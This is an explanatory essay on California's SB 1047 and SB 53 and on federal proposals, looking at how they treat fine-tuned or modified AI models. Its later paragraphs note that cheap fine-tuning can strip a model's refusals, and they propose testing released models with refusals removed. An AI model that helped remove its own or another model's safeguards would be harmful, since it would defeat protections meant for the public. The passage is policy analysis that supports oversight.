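California's SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required the developer of a very large model to take reasonable care over altered versions as well as the original. Responsibility for an altered version would have passed to the person or company that modified it only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning. The company that published the weights would therefore have stayed responsible for the consequences of a $5 edit, which is roughly the policy someone would support on the grounds that tampering is cheap. Opponents objected that a developer can't foresee everything strangers will do with a model, and that the rule would discourage companies from publishing weights.

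California instead adopted SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and relies on disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish a report before deploying a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

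California counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning by the developer toward its threshold of 10^26 operations. The law is less clear about someone who fine-tunes another company's model for a few minutes. It could be read as making that person the developer of a model above the threshold, or as counting only their own compute, in which case it wouldn't apply. Under either reading, someone planning a crime would be unlikely to file a report, and the revenue limit would exempt almost anyone in this position from the heaviest duties.

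The federal debate in July 2026 was more about models' origin and capabilities than about who had modified them. Modification would complicate both main proposals. A ban on Chinese models would need to define when a modified model stops being Chinese, because an American company could fine-tune Kimi K3 for a small sum and publish the result under its own name. A strict rule on origin might even cover a model like Inkling, which was trained partly on the outputs of Chinese models.

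Mandatory testing raises the same difficulty. Requiring a new test for every altered version of a tested model would leave regulators with thousands of tests for Hugging Face alone. But if altered versions were exempt and the original test covered only the model as released, a developer could pass because of refusals that someone would remove the next day. Regulators could avoid both problems by requiring the first test to include a version with its refusals removed and its dangerous skills strengthened by fine-tuning. That test would already cover small modifications, and only someone who used more compute than the testers had assumed would need a new one.
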